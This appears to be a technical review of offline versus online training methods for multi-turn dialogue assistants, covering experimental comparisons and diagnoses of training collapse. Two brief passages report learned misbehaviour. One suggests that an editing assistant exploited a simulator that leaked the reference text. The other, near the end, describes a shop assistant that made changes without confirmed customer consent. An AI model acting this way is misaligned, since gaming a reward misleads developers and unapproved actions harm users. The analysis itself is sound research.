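Gao and colleagues made the most detailed comparison when they tested REFUEL. They trained every model from Llama-3 8B. Conversations opened with prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks, and Llama-3.1 70B played the user, writing each next question from the dialogue so far. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the training scores. For the test, each model had 500 five-turn conversations with the same simulated user. GPT-4 compared these with conversations by the original Llama-3 8B, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

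The experiments combined three losses (DPO, RLOO and REBEL) with several kinds of training data. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that uses the other sampled reply's reward as its baseline, and REBEL is the single-turn regression method that REFUEL extends.

| Training data | RLOO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded histories, recorded final replies | 46.4 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Recorded histories, fresh final replies | 44.3 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
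| Own histories, fresh final replies | 48.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Recorded histories, fresh replies at any turn, continued to the end | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| Own histories, fresh replies at any turn, continued to the end | – | – | 56.6 (REFUEL) |

*Win rates in per cent against the untrained model, averaged over the five turns.*

Offline last-turn DPO made the model worse than before training. Replacing the recorded replies with fresh ones raised the win rate by 5.9 points, and replacing the recorded histories as well added another 2.0. With 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the second gain could be noise. The gap of nearly 11 points between offline DPO and REFUEL is too large to be noise.

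The REBEL column separates the causes best because REFUEL uses the same regression. REFUEL scored 56.3% after its first round of training and 56.6% after its second. Based on the first-round score, using the model's own histories instead of recorded ones added 2.7 points when training covered only the last turn and 2.1 when it covered every turn. Training on every turn instead of only the last added 2.7 points with recorded histories and 2.1 with the model's own. Gao and colleagues conclude that methods using the model's own histories consistently beat those using recorded ones. Their RLOO results contradict this, since training at every turn from recorded histories scored 50.2%, while training on the last turn of the model's own conversations scored 48.0%.

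The results for individual turns are fairly consistent with history mismatch. DPO trained on fresh replies to recorded histories won 56.2% of comparisons at the first turn but only 48.8% at the fifth. When trained on its own histories, it fell from 56.8% to 52.4%. REFUEL rose from 55.2% to 58.6%. At the fourth and fifth turns it beat Llama-3.1 70B, which had none of this training, though the larger model had the higher average, 61.2%. The improvements are still modest. Llama-3.1 8B, a newer release of the starting model, averaged 55.4% without any of this training, more than every trained model except REFUEL.

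RLOO trailed DPO by 2.5 to 7.3 points in three of the four matched settings. Of the methods tested, RLOO is the most similar to PPO and GRPO, so the results support training on fresh data but not the use of policy gradients. Gao and colleagues left out PPO because its critic needs too much memory, and they considered it impractical for multi-turn conversations.

REFUEL is also online only in a weak sense, because the current model generated each round's whole dataset before that round's updates began. All the conversations behind its first-round score of 56.3% therefore came from Llama-3 8B before any REFUEL training, which makes that round offline under the definition in *DeepSeekMath*. New conversations from the improved model then added only 0.3 points. The benefit seems to have come from using conversations between this model and this user, rather than from refreshing them as the model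 changed.

A second experiment refreshed the data after every 32 conversations, but took the user's questions from datasets in a fixed order. On Anthropic HH, whose questions were written by people, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the untrained model. When trained only on the last turn, REBEL won 80.2% with its own histories and 79.6% with recorded ones. On UltraInteract, the figures were 79.6%, 73.4% and 70.4%. When trained at every turn from recorded histories, which had worked well with the simulated user, REBEL won only 34.4% and RLOO 33.3%. Two different losses failed in the same way, so the data probably caused the problem. Gao and colleagues did not include fully offline methods in this experiment.

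### Editing, code and mathematics

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared offline DPO with online DPO and PPO. The assistant, built on Llama-3.1 8B, helped a simulated user edit a document, write code or solve a mathematics problem. GPT-4o-mini played the user, who had a goal but didn't state it fully at the start.

To value a reply, they let the model and the simulator continue the conversation for a limited number of turns, and averaged a reward over the continuations:

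$$R = S_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda n, 1) + S_{\text{judge}}$$

$S_{\text{task}}$ measures task success, $n$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and $S_{\text{judge}}$ is a language model's rating of qualities such as engagement. A clarifying question can therefore have a high value if it leads to a better document three messages later.

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Code (pass rate) | Mathematics (accuracy) | Interactivity on the three tasks |
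|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| None, with a prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68 / 42 / 58 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 / 47 / 50 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 / 52 / 60 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 / 41 / 52 |

*Results of Wu and colleagues. BLEU measures how far the wording overlaps with a reference document. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated interactivity, shown here out of 100.*

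PPO came first in editing and code. In mathematics, it scored 2.5 points below offline DPO and half a point below the fine-tuned model it started from. The test had only 200 mathematics problems, so these are gaps of five problems and one problem. With accuracies around 15%, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the order of the methods in mathematics could easily change with another set of problems.

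Online DPO beat offline DPO on all three tasks, but by only 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 points. These gains can't be attributed entirely to online data, because Wu and colleagues started online DPO from the finished offline model, so it received more training overall. PPO likewise continued from the supervised model. To isolate the effect of fresh conversations, they would have had to give the offline model the same number of extra updates on old data. Interactivity rose more, by 5 to 10 points with online DPO, but the training reward included a similar rating, so further optimisation ought to improve it.

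The offline data were also unusually good, because they came from conversations with the simulator and the same forward-looking reward had ranked the replies. This may be why offline DPO did so much better here than in the experiment with REFUEL, where its pairs came from an existing dataset and the reward model scored only the final replies. After the simulated tests, a study with 201 people compared CollabLLM with assistants trained without the collaborative reward, so it can't show whether people would prefer the online or the offline version.

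### A simulator that helped in mathematics and hurt in editing

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B on two of the same tasks to compare offline DPO with GRPO on recorded histories and GRPO in full conversations. In mathematics, the reward was 1 if a judge model accepted the final answer and 0 otherwise; in editing, it was the BLEU score of the final document. Conversations lasted up to seven rounds. In each test of 200 problems, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user and judged the mathematics.

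| Training | Mathematics (accuracy) | Editing (BLEU) | Tokens per editing conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2,470 |
| Offline DPO | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 2,380 |
| GRPO on recorded histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3,090 |
| Interactive GRPO, prompted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4,000 |
| Interactive GRPO, calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2,270 |

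*Results of Wang and colleagues, with standard deviations over three runs.*

The paper states that "Interactive RL consistently outperforms the Static Context baseline". With a simulator that was only prompted, this was true in mathematics but false in editing, where interactive training scored 7.7 points below GRPO on recorded histories and 6.1 below the untrained model, and its conversations grew much longer. Averaged over the two tasks, it did no better than offline DPO. The calibrated version had the highest score on both tasks, but its lead of 0.8 points over recorded histories in editing was smaller than either standard deviation. The evidence that interaction itself helps therefore comes almost entirely from mathematics.

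Calibration here means fine-tuning the simulator before the assistant's training begins. Wang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Qwen3-235B played the user in conversations with the untrained Gemma model. It could see the reference solution and had instructions to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort. This produced 1,860 conversations about mathematics and 16,028 about editing.
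2. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to reproduce the user's side of these conversations.
3. They froze the resulting simulator and trained the assistant with it.

If $g$ is the reference solution and $T_\phi$ the simulator with parameters $\phi$, the second step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h \log T_\phi(x_{h+1} \mid g, s_h, y_h)\right]$$

which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the assistant's messages left out of the loss.

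The messages came from Qwen3-235B, which also played the user in the test, so calibration made the training user more like the test user. The paper nevertheless describes this as alignment with real human behaviour. The jump from 26.1 to 34.6 in editing is good evidence that resemblance to the test user matters, but it doesn't show that the assistant would work better with people.

The recorded histories also complicate the comparison because Qwen3-235B played the user in them, as it did in the test. GRPO on recorded histories therefore trained on messages from the test user, while interactive GRPO with the prompted simulator did not. The calibrated simulator allows a better comparison because it imitates the same user. With that simulator, interactive training leads by 6.5 points in mathematics.

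Wang and colleagues discuss the gains in mathematics but not the fall in editing. They do warn that prompted simulators in general tend to agree too readily and to give away the answer. Ready agreement wouldn't explain the fall very well, because the reward depended only on the final document and praise from the simulator could not raise it. Giving away the answer could explain the fall, because if the simulator, which can see the reference document, reveals passages from it, the assistant can earn a high BLEU score by drawing out more of them. That skill is useless with a user who does not reveal the text.

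It's also unclear whether interactive training taught the assistant to recover from its own mistakes, the benefit the theory predicts. In one run, Wang and colleagues examined 29 mathematics problems that the untrained model had failed and the calibrated one solved. They attribute 62% of these successes to solving the problem directly, 24% to reading its structure correctly at the first attempt, and 14% to a better algebraic strategy. These improvements look more like better mathematics than better recovery. In one 14-message conversation, for example, the untrained model misread a nested square root and kept repeating the error despite the user's corrections, while the trained model read it correctly and needed no correction.

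*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also found that whether multi-turn training helps depends on the simulator. It compared single-turn reinforcement learning, which needs no simulator, with multi-turn training against several simulators, using the same judges, scoring rubric and algorithm. Only training with a sufficiently human-like simulator consistently matched or improved on single-turn training. In WildBench, one of the tests, the assistant writes only the final response, so the scores can't reflect good questions earlier in a conversation and may underrate the multi-turn models.

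The ranking of two training methods can reverse between offline tests and live conversations. *IntentRL* (2026) trained an agent to ask clarifying questions before a system researches and writes a report. Supervised fine-tuning produced better questions than GRPO when quality was measured offline on recorded histories, but in live conversations it was worse both at finding out what the user wanted and at producing a good report. This comparison did not test DPO.

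### Feedback on whole conversations

Online methods often differ from offline ones in both their data and their feedback, receiving a score for the whole conversation instead of ratings of single replies. Shani and colleagues at Google separated these two advantages by comparing online methods with each other.

In their main task, Education Dialogue, a teacher explains a topic to a student who prefers to learn in a certain way, such as through discussion. Gemini Ultra generated the original conversations, and the researchers trained small T5 models to play both roles. One version of the teacher learned from comparisons of single replies, and another from comparisons of complete conversations. Both used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on preferences and then optimises the policy against it. Gemini Ultra judged the comparisons in place of human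 raters.

With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the finished teacher trained on whole conversations beat the other in 54.8% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82.0% at 3 billion. Both teachers had trained online, so fresh data can't explain the difference between them.

A more demanding baseline sampled two replies, continued the conversation after each and labelled the replies according to which conversation turned out better, so its labels included information about long-term effects. The teacher trained on whole conversations still won 59.2% of comparisons with this baseline, judged this time by the smaller Flan-T5 XL. Shani and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date as the policy changed, because they were based on conversations continued under an early policy. The rankings were not entirely consistent, since RLHF on whole conversations beat RLHF on single replies directly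 but won fewer comparisons against the original fine-tuned teacher (78.8% versus 83.6%).

The paper's own algorithm, MTPO (multi-turn preference optimisation), dispenses with the reward model. The current policy holds two conversations about the same topic, and a preference model estimates the probability that the first is better. In its idealised form, with $k$ counting the iterations, the update is

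$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\, \pi_k(y \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta Q_k(s,y)}$$

Here $Q_k$ is the chance that a conversation continuing with reply $y$ will beat a fresh one from the current policy, minus the KL penalty. $\eta$ is the step size, and $\alpha$ controls the pull towards the reference model. Shani and colleagues prove that this process converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the KL penalties are included. In practice, they trained a critic to estimate the advantages. One variant, which uses a mixture of the current and reference policies as its opponent, beat conversation-level RLHF in 71.2% of comparisons using the smaller models and 86.1% using the larger ones.

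They also trained a model to act as a car dealer and sell at the highest price. A standard policy gradient method trained directly on the price earned an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO earned 57.1 when trained on comparisons based on those prices. With models learned from preference data, MTPO reached 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. Comparisons between two conversations were thus almost as useful for training as the prices.

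Two of the earlier experiments suggest the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues kept the recorded histories but trained REBEL at every turn and scored the finished conversations, which improved results as much as switching to the model's own histories did. In an editing test, Wu and colleagues found that rewards based on simulated continuations led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than rewards for the immediate reply. Offline developers can get some of this benefit if someone has scored each recorded conversation as a whole.

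### How often the data need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online training of Llama-3.1 8B on single-turn questions. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For general requests, taken from real conversations with ChatGPT, a reward model scored the replies, and DPO trained on the best and worst replies to each request. Offline DPO also used the model's own replies, but they were all generated before training began.

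| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

*Results of Lanchantin and colleagues. Math500 shows accuracy; the other two tests use judge models to score answers to general requests.*

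Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement on each test. In mathematics, refreshing the replies every 100 updates recovered the rest. For general requests, Lanchantin and colleagues found a gap of 100 updates too unstable. However, with only 1,000 prompts, this gap meant training on the same replies about three times before replacing them, so the instability may have come from repetition as much as from the age of the replies. A gap of 10 updates worked almost as well as continuous refreshing on AlpacaEval but less well on Arena-Hard.

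Online DPO and GRPO trained on equally fresh data, and neither was generally better. DPO scored 8 points higher on AlpacaEval, GRPO scored 4 points higher on Arena-Hard, and their mathematics scores were almost equal. The source of the replies mattered more than the choice of loss, at least for single questions.

Semi-online training lets dialogue developers run many slow conversations in parallel while the model continues to learn. But the tolerance for old data may not carry over to multi-turn conversations, where the earlier turns go out of date along with the replies. REFUEL still did well in experiments with very infrequent refreshes, but these had only two rounds, so they can't show how much refreshing more often would help.

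*Iterative Policy Optimization* proposes a version of this compromise for real deployment. In each round, the developer releases the current assistant, records its conversations over days or weeks, and trains a second model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its history and the next reply. Single-turn GRPO then improves the assistant by generating new replies to the recorded histories and using the predictions as rewards. The developer releases the improved assistant and starts again. No simulator has to answer the new replies, because the second model predicts the outcome directly. The paper proves that complete conversations can't get worse on average if the predictions are correct and the new policy chooses replies with at least as high a predicted value as the old policy's at every history.

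The predictions are reliable only for replies like those in the logs, so the paper suggests varying the assistant's tone, length or use of emoji while collecting data. In six negotiation tasks, the method outperformed single-turn and multi-turn baselines over several rounds. Language models played both sides of each negotiation, so the experiments simulated deployment without real customers.

### Unequal budgets, familiar users and tuning

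The online and offline models in these studies differ in more than the freshness of their data, and most of the other differences favour the online models. In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, offline DPO had more pairs than the online version, 205,000 against 64,100, but 76.9% of them came from single-turn conversations and only 1.4% from five-turn ones, or about 2,900 pairs. When the online version used the model's own histories, each length from one to five turns made up about a fifth of the pairs, which gave it about 12,800 five-turn examples. Training on fresh replies to recorded histories used only about 2,100. Part of the online models' advantage in late turns may therefore come from more practice with long conversations. Selecting recorded conversations to match the online lengths would have tested this.

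The online and offline methods also used unequal amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues' interactive training in mathematics consisted of only ten updates, but each used 8,192 conversations, or about 82,000 in total, and a run took four to eight hours on 32 GPUs. The same computation could have generated many more offline pairs from the same simulator, which might have narrowed the gap. Ten updates are also too few to show whether training would have remained stable, so the comparison includes the benefits of interactive GRPO but may miss its main risk, instability.

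The shared simulators are a more serious problem. Llama-3.1 70B simulated the user both in REFUEL's training and in the test conversations that GPT-4 compared, whereas the offline DPO model was not trained on this simulator's messages. When Gao and colleagues replaced recorded histories with the model's own, they also replaced the dataset's user with the test user, so the gain of 2 to 3 points combines two effects. The prompted simulator in Wang and colleagues' editing test shows how large the effect of changing the user can be. Sharing a judge between training and testing can cause a similar problem. In Education Dialogue, Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences for training and then judged which teacher was best. A test with a simulator and a judge that were not used to train any of the models would help, and a test with people would be better still.

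The effect of tuning is harder to assess. Gao and colleagues set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.3 for offline data, 0.03 for fresh replies to recorded histories and 0.1 for the two other variants. Giving each method a suitable setting is reasonable, but the rows of their table then differ in $\beta$ as well as in data. Tuning may also have affected the results for CollabLLM's offline DPO. The original paper reported gains of 4.2 points in editing and 4.5 in mathematics. When Wang and colleagues reproduced the method as a baseline, it improved editing by 0.9 points and mathematics not at all. They used the official code with a different model and simulator, which may fully explain the smaller gains, but researchers also tend to put more work into their own method than into a competitor's.

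*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) avoids many of these problems. It compares interactive GRPO with a variant that also learns from the user's immediate reaction to each reply. Both start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and use the same simulator prompt, training data, optimiser and limit on conversation length, and the researchers trained each three times. However, both methods are online, so the design would need a third model, trained with DPO on recorded conversations from that simulator, to show what online training adds.

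## Observed training runs: collapse and run-to-run differences

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to book restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions for simulated customers. They tested each run at the checkpoint that had done best on separate validation tasks. One GRPO run, in which the assistant also had to write notes about each task, collapsed after step 80, and its success rate was about 10% by step 90. Its published score comes from step 30. Choosing the best checkpoint makes sense for a developer who wants a good model, but readers can't tell from such scores how often training fails.

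### What the logs show

Developers who watch for collapse usually plot the average reward and four other quantities. The *reward spread* is the standard deviation of the rewards from several rollouts with the same starting point. *Entropy* measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

$$H=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $s$ is the text so far. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and largest if all tokens are equally likely. The other two are the gradient norm and the KL divergence from the reference model.

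*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked all of these except the KL divergence on four tasks, none of them dialogue. Bandit is a single choice between options with random payoffs. In Sokoban the model pushes boxes around a grid, in Frozen Lake it crosses a grid where moves can randomly go in the wrong direction, and in WebShop it looks for a product in a simulated online shop. Training on WebShop went well, but several runs on the games improved and then collapsed.

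| Game | Reward spread | Average reward | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | drops sharply at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | spikes at step 90 |
| Bandit | lowest around step 70 | peaks at step 120 | spikes at step 170 |
| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 | spikes at step 110 |

*Signs of collapse in the PPO runs of Wang and colleagues.*

They treat a falling reward spread as an early warning, but the spread also falls when training succeeds. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the spread at success rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at a 50% success rate and 0.22 at 95%. In Frozen Lake the average reward was close to its best when the spread dropped, so a developer watching at step 40 would have had little reason for alarm. The gradient spikes came too late to be useful warnings. In Sokoban the reward collapsed 100 steps before the spike, so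 the spike can't have started the decline.

After a run collapses, the model's text can be repetitive or meaningless. In Bandit, the model's early outputs discussed what the names of the options might mean and how much reward each would give. Later outputs repeated a few fixed phrases, which *RAGEN* calls an "Echo Trap". The model that Dou trained to answer questions from documents ended up writing garbled text. At step 100, it still consulted a document in 96% of its outputs but gave no answer in the required format in 88%, and by step 150 it had stopped consulting documents.

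Entropy can therefore rise or fall during a collapse. Repetition tends to lower it, and garbled text raises it. A healthy run also usually loses some entropy as the model concentrates probability on fewer choices, so a gradual fall is less suspicious than a sudden jump.

### PPO did not always outlast GRPO

On Bandit and Sokoban, PPO collapsed later than GRPO and reached higher scores. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable, and *RAGEN* suggests that the random moves made the expected reward hard for PPO's critic to predict. Bandit has only one turn, so at least some of this instability is not caused by having multiple turns.

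In *Turn-PPO*, Li and colleagues found a clearer advantage for PPO. GRPO crashed on Sokoban with both models they tried, and on WebShop with a model that wrote long reasoning, while PPO completed training in all three cases. But *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking with a 4-billion-parameter model. GRPO succeeded in 68.6% of WebShop tasks and PPO in 61.9%, and GRPO was also slightly ahead on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks.

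Tuning may explain part of this disagreement. Li and colleagues had to set the critic's learning rate to 5 to 10 times the policy's, and slight changes to either rate could make training fail. Randomness in the environment may also contribute. In Frozen Lake, as in dialogue, the model doesn't control what happens after its move. If that randomness is what hurt PPO in Frozen Lake, unpredictable customers could hurt it in dialogue too.

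### Reasoning that ignores the request

A model can also get worse while its entropy looks healthy. Suppose a booking assistant writes private reasoning before each reply. If it reasons that it should "check the details first" whether the customer wants a new flight or a refund, and puts this in ten different ways, its entropy stays high although its reasoning has nothing to do with the request. *RAGEN-2* calls this *template collapse* and explains it with a standard identity. For input $X$ and reasoning $Z$,

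$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

Ordinary entropy plots track $H(Z\mid X)$, the variety of reasoning for a given input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, can fall to zero without these plots showing it.

To estimate how much the reasoning depends on the input, the researchers compute how probable a piece of reasoning is after each prompt in the batch. If it depends on the input, its probability should usually be highest after the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, generic reasoning would be matched to the right prompt only 1.6% of the time. Across training runs, one version of this measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. This measure is therefore the better monitor, though it still leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained.

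*RAGEN-2* traces template collapse to prompts whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. The researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradient from the rewards separately from the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus. The reward gradient grew with the variance, but the other was about the same for every group. When rewards barely differ, the KL and entropy terms could dominate the update, and neither depends on what the customer asked for. However, the paper is inconsistent about the lowest-variance group, describing its reward gradient as nearly vanishing in one place and as substantial but uninformative in another.

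### From symptoms to causes

Logs record which quantities change together and in what order, but this doesn't identify a cause. If entropy rises ten steps before the reward falls, the rise may have caused the fall, or an excessive learning rate may have caused both, affecting entropy first. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change the suspected cause, keep everything else the same and repeat the run with several seeds. Even then, the change may affect the reward in some other way. For example, a measure that holds entropy down may also slow every other change to the policy.

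Li and colleagues tried several such changes in the WebShop setting where GRPO crashed most often, which used a 1.7-billion-parameter model that wrote long reasoning. They suspected that swings in the normalised rewards were destroying the policy's diversity, so they removed the division by the standard deviation, but training still crashed. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference. Spreading the same number of rollouts over more questions delayed the crash but did not prevent it.

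The KL penalty result fits poorly with the explanation in *RAGEN-2*. However, the two papers study different failures, and a model could write generic reasoning for a long time before its reward crashes. Li and colleagues also conclude that loss of diversity was probably not the main problem, but their evidence is indirect because they looked at the spread of rewards rather than the variety of the text.

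In another of their comparisons, they switched off written reasoning and trained the same model on the same task with GRPO. Training did not crash, and the average reward reached 0.78. Long reasoning therefore seems to have contributed to the crashes, but switching off written reasoning changes several things at once, including the length of the rollouts and the kind of text the model writes.

Normalisation did matter in a different setting. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained teams of language models on mathematics and search. Standard GRPO normalises the rewards of all team members with the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If member $k$ takes part in attempts with mean reward $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, its expected squared gradient is roughly proportional to

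$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose 90% of all attempts succeed, but one team member acts mainly when things go wrong, and only half of its attempts succeed. The factor is then 4.6, compared with 1 under separate normalisation. Normalising each member's rewards separately largely removed the gradient spikes, which is good evidence that the shared statistics had caused them. A single assistant has no teammates, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary dialogue training.

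Groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward probably didn't start the collapse of the model trained by Dou, but they kept it from recovering. At step 50, 21.1% of the model's outputs broke the format rules, and by step 100, 90.5% did. With two rollouts per group, if violations were independent, both would break the rules in about 4% of groups at step 50 and 82% at step 100, so nearly every group still contained a valid answer when the decline began.

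### Good responses become less probable

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, propose a cause that acts earlier. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine, and tracked the probability each model assigned to its own correct responses. GRPO should raise this probability, but in the run they examine most closely, it hardly changed at first. Between steps 60 and 120 it declined slowly while the reward kept rising, and then it fell steeply as the gradient norm exploded. They call this stagnation and decline in probability *lazy likelihood displacement*.

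Penalising a bad response can make a good one less probable because both depend on the same parameters. Consider only the model's last layer. Suppose an update of size $\eta$ trains on token $y_j$, which has advantage $A_j$ and follows a context that the model represents by the vector $h_j$. The log-probability of another token $y$, in a context with vector $h$, then changes by about

$$\eta\, A_j\,\langle e_y-\pi,\; e_{y_j}-\pi_j\rangle\,\langle h,h_j\rangle$$

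Here $e_y$ is a vector with 1 for token $y$ and 0 for all others, $\pi$ and $\pi_j$ are the model's probabilities for the next token in the two contexts, and the angle brackets denote inner products. If the tokens and their contexts are similar, both inner products are positive, so a negative advantage for $y_j$ also lowers the probability of $y$.

The first product grows as the model becomes less certain. With a vocabulary of two tokens, comparing a token with itself in the same context gives a product of 0.02 if the token has probability 0.9, but 1.62 if it has probability 0.1. This interference therefore affects a confident model much less than an uncertain one, so a decline in confidence can lead to further decline.

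In the search task, good and bad responses often started alike. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of failed responses found the same documents as the first search in a successful one, so GRPO was penalising useful searches. The penalty alone doesn't necessarily make these searches less likely, because GRPO also reinforces them in successful responses, and in a plain policy gradient the two effects balance on average.

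Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence by testing single updates. They took checkpoints from different points in the run, sampled eight responses to each of 50 questions, and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. For each question, they applied one GRPO update, measured the change in the probability of the correct responses, and reset the parameters. At checkpoints between steps 120 and 140, the probability fell for more than half of the questions. A single GRPO update can therefore make correct responses less probable, but this doesn't establish that such decreases cause collapse.

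They tested that link by penalising falls in the probability of responses that had scored average or better. A 3-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 200 without the penalty and around step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.2, it was still stable at step 500, where the published curve ends. Training stayed stable for longer as the penalty increased, which strengthens the case for the link. But the penalty also restrains other changes to the policy, so the benefit may come partly from the policy changing more slowly overall.

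### Tool output and mismatched software

The model's uncertainty may begin with text it didn't write. Both models that Deng and colleagues tested gave lower probabilities to the responses that followed each additional round of search results. They report that *SimpleTIR* (2025), a paper on tool use, attributes collapse to improbable incorrect responses, which can produce extremely large probability ratios. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.004 has a ratio of 4, while one that starts at 0.5 can never exceed a ratio of 2. PPO's one-sided clipping doesn't limit a large ratio when the advantage is negative, so the update pushes the token's probability down very strongly.

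In dialogue, the outside text comes from users. A simulator's messages resemble the output of other language models, so they may be easier for the assistant to predict than search results are. Real customers' messages might be harder to predict than search results, because they contain typing errors and abrupt changes of subject. The search experiments can't show whether either is true.

Ratios can also differ from 1 before any update. To save time, developers often sample replies with a fast inference program and train with a different one. Both load the same parameters, but differences in rounding or numerical precision can give slightly different probabilities. Let $\mu$ be the probabilities in the sampling program and $\pi$ those in the training program. The average training direction with respect to the model's raw scores for the next token (its logits) is then

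$$\sum_y \mu(y)\,(e_y-\pi)=\mu-\pi$$

This is zero only if the programs agree. The earlier proof that baselines add no bias requires it to be zero, so when the programs disagree, a baseline can bias the gradient as well as reduce its noise. Small disagreements also accumulate over long conversations. Under the assumptions used earlier for outdated rollouts, a typical disagreement of 1% per token gives the ratio for 1,000 tokens a variance of about 0.1, and a disagreement of 5% gives about 11.

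According to Deng and colleagues, a blog post by Liu and colleagues (2025), *When Speed Kills Stability*, attributes collapse to this mismatch. *T²PO* also warns that low-precision sampling and asynchronous training, in which conversations can come from older versions of the policy, make instability worse. The experiment on outdated rollouts mentioned earlier shows that sampling from a different policy can harm training, but it didn't test mismatched software. Testing that would require repeating a collapsing run with the same seeds and settings after making the two programs agree.

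Deng and colleagues object that neither improbable tokens nor mismatched software explains why PPO is more stable than GRPO in comparable search experiments. They add that rewards often decline before the gradient explodes. However, PPO also collapsed in the games of *RAGEN*, which weakens the first objection. The explanations are also compatible, since tool output could make responses improbable, mismatched software could distort their ratios, and the resulting updates could lower the probability of good responses.

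### Booking conversations that go in circles

*T²PO* adds another diagnosis, hesitation, in which agents keep reasoning after they have in effect decided what to do, or repeat turns that make no progress. Its experiments covered shopping, games and search, but Bao and colleagues observed something similar in dialogue.

Their simulated customer was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. To imitate customers who leave things out, a program gave each sentence in the customer's later messages a 40% chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]". About 70% of the conversations that plain GRPO produced during this training contained an exactly repeated tool call, such as the same restaurant search made twice. Of the conversations with a repeat, 77–84% ran to the limit of 16 turns, compared with 27–41% of those without one, and they scored lower (35–38 against 53–61). Bao and colleagues suggest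 that the policy repeated calls because its entropy was low and nothing in the history marked the first call as a failure.

Difficult bookings probably lead to both repetition and failure, so the link between the two doesn't show that repetition makes bookings fail. A modified version of GRPO in the same study didn't reduce exact repeats, but fewer of its conversations reached the turn limit. Looping can also occur without reinforcement learning. In a customer-service test, an untrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters almost never succeeded because it kept calling tools instead of talking to the customer.

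Training can also teach a model bad habits while the reward improves. In that online-shop test, the reward depended only on the final state of the database. Training with customers whose messages arrived complete raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9%. But when a customer's "yes" to a proposed change was later masked, the trained model made the change anyway in 78% of cases. The untrained model did so in 18% of cases and asked again in 74%. The trained model would presumably also go ahead if a customer's "no" were masked.

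### How much repeated runs differ

Bao and colleagues ran some configurations of their booking experiment three times. One set of GRPO runs began from the original 2-billion-parameter model. Another began after a *cold start*, a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in this case on 33 of the model's own successful conversations.

| Start of GRPO training | Three runs | Difference between best and worst |
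|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.2, 71.8, 69.1 | 6.1 |
| After a cold start | 69.6, 62.0, 55.8 | 13.8 |

*Success rates in per cent with masked customers, from Bao and colleagues.*

Some of this variation is noise from testing. Each model attempted 70 bookings twice, so a success rate around 70% has a standard error of up to about 4 points, and three tests of one unchanged model could easily differ by 6 points. The 13.8-point gap is harder to explain by noise, so it probably reflects real differences in training. Elsewhere in the study, repeated tests of one trained shop-assistant model show how large the noise can be. It scored 46.1% in its first evaluation and 37.3% in each of the next two, and the retests made two apparent findings disappear.

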